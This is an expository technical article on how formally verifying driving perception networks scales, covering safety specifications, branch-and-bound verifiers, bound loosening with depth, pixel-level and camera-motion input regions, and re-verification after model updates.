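# The cost of formally verifying perception networks in autonomous driving, and what it means for re-verification after model updates

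## What does it mean to prove that a perception network is safe?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated specification. Researchers have used it to prove conventional software correct, such as the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, and over the past decade they have extended it to neural networks. For a neural network, the aim is to prove that the output is acceptable for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has run. Such a guarantee would be useful in automated driving, where neural networks interpret camera images and a wrong interpretation can cause a crash. But proofs about driving networks take a lot of computation, and engineers keep changing the networks after verifying them.

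A perception network takes in a camera image as an array of numbers and outputs a description of the scene that the rest of the driving software can use. The description may consist of boxes around objects, the position of the lane, or a waypoint, the point in the image that the vehicle should head for next. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a cut-down object detector in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on an annual contest between verification programs. The detector takes a colour image 52 pixels square and returns 125 numbers for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid. These numbers encode the positions, classes and confidence scores of five candidate boxes per cell.

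Other networks have much smaller outputs. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, drove a one-tenth-scale car around a track with a network that turns a 224 × 224 colour image into a single number w between 0 and 1. The waypoint's column is 224w rounded down, and its row is always 75.

Such a network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. If the layers are g₁, …, gₙ, the whole network is the function f(x) = gₙ(… g₂(g₁(x)) …). A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, which is a linear step, and then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit) to each resulting number. The ReLU is defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each number the layer outputs is the value of one neuron. For example, a neuron that computes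 ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) outputs 0.6 for the inputs 1 and 0.2, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 1. Training sets the weights and biases. They are fixed after training, so f is then an ordinary, though very large, mathematical function, which is why one can hope to prove anything about it.

### The safety property

Two sets turn "safe" into something provable. The input region, D_in, is the set of inputs that the proof must cover. The safe output set, D_out, contains the outputs that count as safe for that region. In Cheng and Yan's formulation the network is safe if

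for all x in D_in: f(x) is in D_out.

For the waypoint network, suppose that D_in contains camera images from a straight stretch of road, and that the lane covers columns 78 to 145 at row 75 in all of them. The safe output set is then the interval from 0.35 to 0.65, since 224 × 0.35 falls in column 78 and 224 × 0.65 falls in column 145. The property is that 0.35 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.65 for every image x in D_in, which means that the network always places the waypoint inside the lane on these images.

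The example also shows how much work is needed before any proof starts. Someone has to choose the region and the safe set together, and any mistake in that choice carries over into the proof. A single interval is useful only if the lane sits in roughly the same place in every image of the region. If D_in mixed left-hand and right-hand bends, the interval would have to be so wide that it ruled out almost nothing.

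The safe set can come from vehicle physics. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used a driving simulator and small networks that output a steering command directly. Their lane is 3.5 metres wide and their car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on either side. A car with wheelbase L, travelling at speed v with a steering error Δδ held for T seconds, drifts sideways by about v²T²Δδ / 2L. At 20 mph, with a wheelbase of about 3 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of roughly 0.84 degrees moves the car 0.668 metres, to the edge of the lane.

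That figure is the safety limit, and it depends partly on judgement, because the 1.85 seconds was fitted to the point at which simulated laps on one road began to leave the lane. The limit was also applied to the average error along the route. Applying it to the single worst frame rejected networks that drove cleanly, because a brief spike in steering has little lasting effect on the car's path.

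### Proofs and tests

A test checks the network's output for one input, so passing tests establish a property only for the inputs tested. A proof establishes it for a whole region of inputs at once, and the difference in coverage can be very large. Ghalan and colleagues took 133 camera positions along a simulated arterial road and let the strength of a disturbance such as fog vary at each one. Even ten strengths per position would give 10¹³³ combinations. They bounded the steering error over all of these combinations, and over every strength in between, in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

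In their results, it mattered whether a check covered the conditions between the test points. For one network trained only on clear weather, the average steering error on the arterial road was 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog but 1.01, just over the limit, at a strength of 0.41. With low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. A check of only the captured images, which were either clear or fully degraded, would have passed the network in both conditions, although in the simulator the car left its lane on every lap in both.

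The opposite mismatch also occurred. A network trained on fog, night and low sun as well as clear weather stayed in its lane throughout its fog and night laps, yet the proof failed. Ghalan and colleagues confirmed that the network violated the property as stated, and that the failure was not due to a loose calculation, by finding assignments of strengths, different at each camera position, that pushed the average error to about 1.2 times the tolerance. No weather setting in the simulator varies along the road like that, so the violation may not matter much on an actual road. A proof must hold for every input in the specified region, which may include cases the engineer did not mean to cover.

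A proof is also not permission to drive. Ghalan and colleagues point out that "certified", in the verification literature, means only that a computed bound stayed under a threshold. The first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026, call for manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). For now, a formal proof is something a manufacturer might add to that evidence.

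### One image or a whole region

Most published proofs about image networks establish only local robustness, which concerns a small region around a single input. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier N, a network that assigns each input a label, as δ-locally-robust at an input x₀ if every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ gets the same label as x₀. For a camera image of a stop sign, this typically means that changing each pixel by at most δ cannot change the label. In the general form above, D_in is the small neighbourhood of x₀, and D_out is the set of outputs in which the original label scores highest.

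This kind of specification is attractive because one image with a known label supplies all of it, so nobody has to describe what a stop sign looks like. But the guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of that image and, as Katz and colleagues note, does not necessarily carry over to unchecked inputs. Someone also has to choose δ for each image, and an image near the boundary between two labels can reasonably tolerate far less change than one deep inside a class.

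Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, illustrate how little such neighbourhoods cover. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with only a handful of inputs, they plotted a slice of the region where "turn weakly left" is the right advice. The provable neighbourhoods of three reference points together covered 4.23% of that slice. They consider such specifications too restrictive to verify unseen data. The traffic-sign problems in the 2026 competition have the same limitation, with three randomly chosen images per network and five neighbourhood sizes around each. Even so, most verification work still evaluates local robustness, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

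A regional property covers a range of inputs with no single reference image at its centre. The waypoint property is one example. Another, from the competition problems supplied by the aerospace company Collins, requires the predicted remaining life of a component to lie in an expected range whenever certain sensor readings lie in given ranges. In both cases, a single run of the network can expose a violation because the safe output set is known in advance.

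Global robustness is harder to prove than local robustness. It requires that any two nearby inputs in the region receive similar outputs, without specifying what those outputs should be. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that a counterexample must therefore be a pair of inputs. A verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once. With the tool they had in 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove local robustness for networks of several hundred neurons and global robustness for networks of a few dozen. Those sizes are long out of date, but one of the two causes they gave for the difference applies to any property defined over an input region. The larger the region, the fewer neurons the verifier can simplify in advance.

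For a vehicle, the regional safety property is the one worth having, because a car encounters new images rather than slightly altered copies of stored photographs. A proof is useful to the extent that those new images fall inside D_in.

### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for all inputs in a region, or to find an input that breaks it. It may report the property as proved, return a counterexample, or stop without an answer because its method was too coarse to decide or it ran out of time. A counterexample is an input in D_in whose output lies outside D_out, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

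Two terms describe how far to trust these outcomes. A sound verifier never calls a false property proved. A complete verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time. (Definitions vary a little at the edges. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, treat a false alarm as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts it against soundness.)

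A verifier used to prove safety must be sound, but many verifiers give up completeness to gain speed. Suppose the waypoint network's true outputs over the region run from 0.40 to 0.60. A fast verifier might compute only that they lie between 0.33 and 0.66. Because that range does not fit inside the safe interval from 0.35 to 0.65, the verifier cannot report a proof even though the network is safe. A computed range of 0.37 to 0.63 would have been enough for a proof. These errors are always on the cautious side, because the computed range may be too wide but never too narrow. A complete verifier would settle the question, for instance by branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces until it can decide each one.

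A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time, so with a deadline it is in practice incomplete. In the competition, every problem has a time limit, 116 seconds each for the collision-avoidance networks and at most 480 seconds each for the traffic signs. When researchers first attempted the collision-avoidance problems, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The scoring reflects what users care about. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

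Even if a verification algorithm is sound, the program that implements it may have bugs. The competition therefore includes synthetic problems with hidden counterexamples, to catch verifiers that report a proof when the property is false. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to the limit of a property can satisfy or violate it depending on how the computer evaluates the network. A proof is therefore more reliable when the property holds with some margin.

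### When the region or the network changes

Everything so far concerns one network and one region. Neither stays put in automated driving.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions for which an automated driving system is specifically designed, including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A simple example is a motorway in daylight without snow. The operational design domain is described in words, while the input region of a proof, D_in, is a set of numerical inputs, and no standard procedure converts the words into the set. An engineer can therefore find that D_in was too small even though the operational design domain has not changed.

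Cheng and Yan's experiment shows how this happens. They verified only the layers after the network's convolutions (its early image-filtering layers), largely because of the limits of the available tools, so their input region was a set of intermediate values. For each neuron feeding the verified layers, they recorded the smallest and largest values that the collected images produced, and added a buffer. As the car drove, they widened the range whenever a new image produced a value outside it. The region that needed a proof grew even though the track stayed the same. This is domain enlargement, which means adding inputs to the region that a proof must cover without changing the network.

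Fine-tuning changes the network instead, by training it further, usually in small steps so that the weights move only slightly. Cheng and Yan mention a learning rate, the factor that scales each training step, of about 10⁻³. Engineers fine-tune to repair mistakes or to take in newly collected images, so the two kinds of change often happen together.

Cheng and Yan formulate two problems based on these changes. In both, f has already been proved safe on D_in, and the safe output set stays the same.

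- **Same network, larger region.** Given the old proof, does f(x) lie in D_out for every x in D_in ∪ Δ_in, where Δ_in is the set of added inputs?
- **Changed network, possibly larger region.** Given the old proof for f, does the fine-tuned network f′ satisfy f′(x) ∈ D_out for every x in D_in ∪ Δ_in? Here Δ_in may be empty, in which case only the weights have changed.

The problems differ in how much of the old proof still applies. If only the region grows, the old theorem still holds on the original region, and only the added inputs remain unverified. If the weights change, the old theorem covers only the previous network, so strictly it guarantees nothing about f′ on any input, even if every weight moved by less than a thousandth.

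Full re-verification, which means proving the property again without using the earlier proof, is always a valid response to either change. Cheng, who worked at the car-parts maker DENSO, and Yan, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, doubted that it was practical. In their experience, the networks in autonomous driving are so complex that a proof can take an enormous amount of time, though they give no figure. They also expected a developer to go through several rounds of enlargement and fine-tuning. If they are right, the developer has to spend that time again in every round, unless part of the old proof still applies to the new problem.

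## Why does proof time grow with the depth and size of a network?

Without its ReLUs, a network would be one linear function, and a short formula would give its smallest and largest outputs over a box of inputs. The ReLUs put bends in the function, which makes proofs slow. Modern verifiers combine two ways of handling the bends. One is to treat each bend as two separate cases, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The other is to approximate the bends, but the errors build up from layer to layer, and the bounds may become too wide to prove anything.

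### Two cases for every unstable neuron

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(z), and the verifier has worked out that z lies between l and h on the input region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout the region and outputs z. If h ≤ 0, it is inactive throughout and outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is linear on the region and causes no difficulty. If l < 0 < h, the neuron is unstable, because some inputs may make it active and others inactive.

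Once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron as active or inactive, only a linear program remains, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. But U unstable neurons have up to 2^U combinations of settings. Ten of them give up to 1,024 combinations, and 30 give up to about 1.07 billion. At a thousandth of a second per combination, checking them all would take 12 days for 30 unstable neurons and about 35 years for 40. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of combinations falls just as quickly when neurons are shown to be stable. If tighter limits show that ten of the neurons are stable, the worst case shrinks by a factor of 1,024.

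### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Probably no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input that satisfies one set of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another. If the output constraints describe unsafe outputs, such an input is a counterexample. NP-completeness means that a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but that no algorithm can find one in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

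In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. To prove hardness, they translate a logical formula into a network that has a suitable input exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. They also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify. In theory, the difficulty depends on the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, because the verifier can try every combination of active and inactive neurons and solve a linear program for each.

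A worst-case result like this means that some networks are hard to verify. It does not show whether a network trained on road images is one of them, or how long verifying any particular network would take. The experiments in *Reluplex* show that verification can be much easier than the worst case. Each of the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks had 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs into cases before tighter limits settled the rest.

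Neuron count alone is a poor guide to proof time, because even among these equally large networks the time depended heavily on the property. One property requires that the network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions. Proving it took an average of 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network. Another property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Proving that one took an average of 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits on 41 networks, and the attempts on four more ran out of time.

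### How bounds loosen from layer to layer

Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on the limits l and h, so a verifier needs tight limits before it starts splitting. The simplest way to compute limits is interval propagation. Suppose a neuron computes z = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b, and each xⱼ lies within rⱼ of a midpoint cⱼ. Then z lies within Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ of Σ wⱼcⱼ + b. The ReLU turns this range, [l, h], into [max(0, l), max(0, h)], which the next layer uses as an input range. This is very fast, but it treats the inputs to each neuron as if they varied independently.

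A small example shows what that assumption costs. Two neurons start with values u and v, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and every layer replaces (u, v) with (u + v, u − v). Each layer also adds fixed offsets large enough to keep every ReLU active, so the ReLUs change nothing and the offsets only shift the midpoints. After one layer both values have a half-width of 2, and interval propagation gets this right. At the second layer it adds two half-widths of 2 and gets 4. But the second layer really computes

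(u + v) + (u − v) = 2u and (u + v) − (u − v) = 2v,

which have a half-width of only 2. The intervals miss the fact that u + v and u − v cannot both be at their extremes, since u + v = 2 requires u = v = 1, and then u − v = 0.

The interval half-width therefore doubles at every layer, while the true half-width doubles every two layers. After ten layers, the interval half-width is 1,024 and the true one is 32. If the safe output set allowed 100 on either side of the midpoint, the network would be safe by a wide margin, but the interval would be about ten times too wide to prove it. After twenty layers, the interval would be 1,024 times wider than the true range.

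Linear bound propagation avoids this problem by writing each neuron as a linear function of the network's inputs and cancelling terms before computing a range. After ten layers it has 32u and 32v plus offsets, which gives the exact half-width of 32. Linear relaxations lose no precision in this example or in any ReLU network whose neurons are all stable on the region.

They lose precision only at unstable neurons, where no single linear function equals the ReLU. The standard approximation is the triangle relaxation. For a neuron with output a = ReLU(z) and limits l < 0 < h, it requires

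a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

On a graph of a against z, these inequalities enclose the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (h, h). The ReLU itself runs along the two lower edges. For l = −1 and h = 1, the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. In general, the gap at z = 0 is −lh/(h − l), so doubling both limits doubles the gap. To save time, linear bound propagation uses only one line below the ReLU, a = αz with α between 0 and 1, and one line above it.

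Depth makes this worse because the errors compound from layer to layer. A gap at one unstable neuron widens the ranges in later layers, so more neurons there count as unstable, and each of those adds a larger gap.

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on two networks that recognise handwritten digits, one with two layers of 256 neurons and the other with four. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, solved 87 of 100 problems for the two-layer network and 44 of 78 for the four-layer network. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the effect of depth, because the deeper network also has twice as many neurons and the problems differed.

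### Branch and bound, step by step

Branch and bound applies a fast approximate method first and splits only when the resulting bound is too loose. A tiny network from Zhou and colleagues is enough to show a complete run. Its inputs are x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], and it computes

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

Suppose the property is that y ≥ −1.5 for every input. (Zhou and colleagues use the stricter limit y ≥ 0, which the input (2, 1) violates, since it gives y = −1.)

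1. **Bound the whole problem.** Over the box, z₁ lies in [−2, 22] and z₂ in [−13, 5], so both neurons are unstable. Replacing ReLU(z₁) with the lower line z₁, and ReLU(z₂) with the top edge of its triangle, gives y ≥ −3.17. That is too low for a proof. The relaxed minimum occurs at the input (2, 1), so the verifier runs the real network there. The result, −1, is safe, so this input is not a counterexample.
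2. **Split on the first neuron, and take the inactive case.** If z₁ ≤ 0, then z₂ can be at most −3. Both neurons output 0, so y = 0 and this case is proved.
3. **Take the active case.** If z₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron is exact, but the approximation of the second still gives only y ≥ −3.17. The verifier has to split again.
4. **Split on the second neuron.** If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = z₁ ≥ 0. If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = z₁ − z₂ = 13 − 4x₁ − 6x₂, which is never below −1. Both cases are proved, and so is the property.

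In this example, the verifier computed five bounds and proved three final cases, although two neurons have four possible combinations of states. It had one fewer case to prove because the split in step 2 also fixed the other neuron. On a large network, whether a proof is feasible depends on eliminating cases this way. The method is sound because the final cases together cover every input. It is complete for ReLU networks because a case with every neuron fixed contains no approximation, and the number of neurons is finite.

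A verifier can also split the inputs, for example by cutting the range of x₁ in half. This narrows the limits of many neurons at once and works for any type of layer. It suits networks with few inputs but not images, because the number of regions to check can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

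Cutting planes reduce the need for splits. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every actual input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. For the tiny network, let δ₁ be 1 when the first neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and define δ₂ the same way for the second neuron. The relaxation lets both take any value in between. Step 2 showed that the second neuron cannot be active while the first is inactive, so the verifier can add δ₂ ≤ δ₁ to rule out some impossible combinations throughout the rest of the search.

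Zhou and colleagues proved 20 of 30 image-classification problems with a verifier that used no cutting planes, and 25 with BICCOS, which infers cutting planes from parts of the search it has already settled. The average number of subproblems per proved property fell from 30,950 to 12,730, but the average time rose slightly, from 29 to 32 seconds. The 32-second average includes the harder problems that only BICCOS could prove.

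### What each subproblem costs

Graphics processors (GPUs) have made branch and bound much faster. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can run on many subproblems in parallel. General linear-programming solvers are poorly suited to this kind of work. On one of the hardest collision-avoidance problems, a GPU method from Zhou and colleagues took 0.0028 seconds per round to tighten the neurons' bounds. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, even when stopped after ten iterations, and its bounds were only slightly more accurate.

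Depth increases the time each subproblem takes as well as the number of subproblems. To bound the neurons in one layer, linear bound propagation substitutes backwards through all the earlier layers, so the number of substitutions for the whole network grows with the square of the depth. Ideally the verifier would repeat the whole calculation after each split, since a split can tighten the limits of other neurons, as it did in step 2. Without the new limit on z₂, that case would have had a bound of −2.78 at best and would have needed another split.

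A full recalculation is often too slow. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing its limits from scratch can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while keeping the old linear functions and re-evaluating them over a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds. Many verifiers have done neither and have used the initial limits for all hidden layers throughout the search.

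Wide layers also need a lot of memory. During the backward substitution, the verifier stores a coefficient for each pair of a neuron it wants to bound and a neuron in the layer it has reached. At four bytes per coefficient, two layers of 4,096 neurons need 16.8 million coefficients, or about 67 megabytes, and two layers of 100,000 neurons need 40 gigabytes. Ladner and colleagues report that the largest GPU on offer in the 2026 competition had 24 gigabytes. A verifier can save memory by skipping stable neurons, exploiting the many zeros in convolutional layers, or processing neurons in batches, though batches take extra time. Memory also limits how many subproblems the GPU can handle in parallel.

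### Attention and other operations beyond ReLU

Splitting a ReLU gives two cases that are each exactly linear, but many other operations are harder to handle. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several values, often four, so it can have four cases. Thirty undecided units of that kind would give about 10¹⁸ combinations. A sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, stays curved however often the verifier splits its range, so splitting reduces the approximation error but never removes it.

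These differences show up only partly in experiments. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years. On the handwritten-digit problems, at least one GPU verifier solved 92% of those with plain ReLU networks but only 32% of those with max pooling, though the max-pooling group had only four networks. A curved activation such as the sigmoid does not by itself make a network difficult to verify, since at least one CPU verifier solved 97% of the sigmoid problems, compared with 77% of the ReLU problems.

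Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs different parts of an image against each other, is a more serious obstacle because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If two such quantities each vary over a range of width w, the best linear lower bound on their product can be off by w²/4. Doubling both widths quadruples this error, whereas doubling the width of a ReLU's input range only doubles its error. The softmax step then exponentiates the resulting scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so every output depends on every score.

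α,β-CROWN can split general nonlinear functions of this kind, but the results so far come from small models. Zhou and colleagues tested a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The earlier version of the verifier proved 59% of the properties, in 22 seconds on average. Their improved version proved 61% in 11 seconds.

### Recent speed-ups

The improvement in that last result comes from clipping. When a verifier fails to prove a subproblem, its linear lower bound may still be high enough to prove the property on part of the input box, so that part needs no further work. The conditions that define a neuron split also rule out parts of the box. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains everything still undecided. In the tiny network, the condition z₁ ≤ 0 restricts x₁ to [−1, 1] and x₂ to [5/7, 1], which is enough to show that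 the second neuron is inactive. Complete clipping uses the same conditions to tighten the limits of individual neurons directly, which is more precise but takes more computation.

Zhou and colleagues compared both versions with α,β-CROWN on three sets of problems from the competition. The table gives the total subproblems and total time for the problems each version solved.

| Problem set | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
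|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million; 115 s | 92.4 million; 99 s | 5.3 million; 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million; 281 s | 3.1 million; 151 s | 1.5 million; 169 s |
| Networks inside computer systems | 4.4 million; 1,581 s | 2.7 million; 1,194 s | 2.1 million; 2,846 s |

Time did not fall in proportion to the number of subproblems. For the controllers, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but saved only 27% of the time. For the computer-system networks, it halved the number of subproblems, but verification took 80% longer because each one took much longer to solve. Clipping helped mainly on hard problems. Most of the collision-avoidance problems took about one second with or without clipping, but one that timed out without it took seven seconds with it.

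The largest gains were on problems that nobody could finish before. One property of a six-input flight controller for a simulated quadrotor was still unproved after three days without clipping. Complete clipping proved it in about 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems, which is roughly the number of combinations that 30 unstable neurons allow. A GPU can now complete a search of that size in a day, but ten more unstable neurons could multiply the work by a thousand.

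Other researchers have changed the order in which a verifier visits the subproblems. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use Monte Carlo tree search to look first where a counterexample seems most likely, judging by how many splits produced a subproblem and how far its bound falls short of a proof. They report speed-ups of up to 24.7 times on 552 problems. Zhang and colleagues use the same two signals in a simpler search called Oliva and report speed-ups of up to 81 times on 690 problems, with a median of 2.2.

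These averages are a poor guide to proofs of safety, because almost all of the speedup comes from properties that turn out to be false. One counterexample ends the search, so finding it early lets the verifier skip the remaining subproblems. When the property is true, the verifier has to settle every subproblem regardless of order, and in those cases Oliva took about as long as ordinary branch and bound.

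## Why do camera images make the problem harder?

Camera images make verification harder in two ways, beyond the difficulties of the network itself. Each image has so many pixel values that splitting the input region into smaller parts is impractical, and nobody has a formula that specifies which images show a pedestrian, a lane or a stop sign.

A 224 × 224-pixel colour image contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. For an aircraft controller with five inputs, halving the range of every input gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes to check. Doing the same for the image gives 2^150,528 boxes, a number with 45,314 digits. Halving only a few of the ranges produces few enough boxes to check but achieves little, because the other inputs keep their full ranges.

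A large input also widens the bounds. Linear bound propagation ends with a linear function of the inputs, Σ cⱼxⱼ + b. If every input can move by δ, the function can move by δ Σ |cⱼ|, which has one term per input. Suppose the coefficients average 0.001 in size and δ is 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Five inputs can then move the output by about 0.00002, but 150,528 inputs can move it by 0.59. The waypoint network's safe interval is only 0.30 wide. The region does contain images in which every pixel shifts in the most harmful direction, so the bound isn't necessarily too loose.

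### Changes to a few pixels

Another kind of input region allows any change to a few pixels, as a faulty sensor element might cause, and keeps the rest of the image fixed. This region is a union of boxes, one for each choice of pixels. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so there are about 21 trillion ways to choose three of them. Checking every choice would take about 670 years at a thousandth of a second each.

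Covering designs reduce the number of proofs needed. If a network keeps its label under any change to a block of 30 pixels, it also keeps it under any change to three pixels in that block, so one proof covers all 4,060 choices of three. Verification then needs a small set of blocks that together contain every possible choice. For example, if any two of seven pixels may change, there are 21 possible pairs, but seven blocks of three pixels contain them all. With the pixels labelled A to G, these blocks can be ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB and GAC, an arrangement known as the Fano plane.

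Larger blocks mean fewer proofs to attempt, but more of the attempts fail. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes CoVerD, a verifier that estimates this trade-off before it starts. In one run, the input was a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, any four of which could change. CoVerD estimated from samples that a fast, incomplete verifier could prove 94% of blocks of 34 pixels but only 66% of blocks of 41. It therefore chose 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels over 137,561 blocks averaging 41. Checking every choice of four pixels separately would have meant about 16 billion checks, some 53,000 times the number of blocks chosen. When a block failed, CoVerD replaced it with smaller blocks that covered the same choices. The proof took 659,326 calls to the fast verifier and 23.49 minutes on eight GPUs.

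Later work has made these proofs faster. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) computed bounds over the smallest convex set that contains all the few-pixel changes, which sped up the hardest problems by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) also allowed subproblems that fix only some of the changed pixels and leave the others free. Its tests excluded images with a known successful attack and set a 30-minute limit for most problems. The verifier proved 99.8% of the remaining problems with three changed pixels, 87% with five (641 of 740, compared with 375 for the strongest earlier verifier) and 57% with six.

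All of these images were 28 or 32 pixels square. An image 224 pixels square has 64 times as many pixels as a 28-pixel-square digit image, and about 260,000 times as many ways to choose three pixels.

### No formula for a pedestrian

For a collision-avoidance network, an engineer can define the input region "another aircraft is directly ahead" as ranges of distance and angle, but there is no comparable way to define a pedestrian in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs would require defining an arm, which is no easier. According to *CAMUS* (2019), a method that could find the number and location of pedestrians in an image without mistakes would already have solved the original problem.

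One way around this is to train a second network to recognise the concept. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a specification network and suggests that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference versions. A property could then require the driving network to brake whenever the second network finds a stop sign. But if the second network misses a sign, the property does not require braking for that image. The verifier also has to analyse two networks instead of one.

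Most proofs therefore establish only local robustness. Designers would like to cover all the relevant neighbourhoods, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that this set has no formal definition either, so people use the neighbourhoods of test images as an estimate. They also found that in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, even the two closest test images differ by 0.33 at some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if a verifier proved robustness to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel around 9,999 of these images, a much larger neighbourhood than usual, the remaining image would lie outside all of those neighbourhoods.

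When a car moves slightly, the edge of a white lane marking moves across the image, and the brightness of a pixel there may jump from 0.2 to 0.9. A neighbourhood of the original image that included the new one would have to let every pixel change by up to 0.7, which is enough to erase the marking. No useful lane detector could give the same output throughout that neighbourhood.

### Using the camera's position as the input

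If only the camera moves, the change in the image depends on six numbers, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation. A verifier can check ranges of values for those numbers instead of letting every pixel vary independently. Ghalan and colleagues made a similar simplification with fog strengths.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, did this for flat objects such as traffic signs and road markings. A homography relates two views of the same flat surface. It moves the point (u₀, v₀) to a new point whose horizontal coordinate is

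u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃),

with a similar formula for the vertical coordinate. The coefficients depend on the camera's focal length, its motion and the position of the surface. Dividing by the lower expression produces perspective, which rotating or stretching a flat picture cannot reproduce.

The method has four steps:

1. For each pixel of the new view, find the matching point in the original image and interpolate between the pixels around it. This gives the pixel's value as a function of the motion, for example of the angle by which the camera turns.
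2. Sample this function at several angles and fit straight lines below and above the samples.
3. Bound how fast the function can change between samples, and shift the lines far enough that it can never cross them.
4. Pass the lines for all pixels to a verifier, which checks whether the label can change.

Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three data sets on a laptop. The table shows the share of images for which they proved that the label stays correct when the camera rotates by up to 5 degrees in one direction. The times and timeouts also include tests in which the camera moved by up to a metre.

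| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Average time to bound the pixels | 42 s | 1,859 s | 293 s |
| Average time to verify | 8 s | 41 s | 5,324 s |
| Timeouts | 0 | 2 | 178 |

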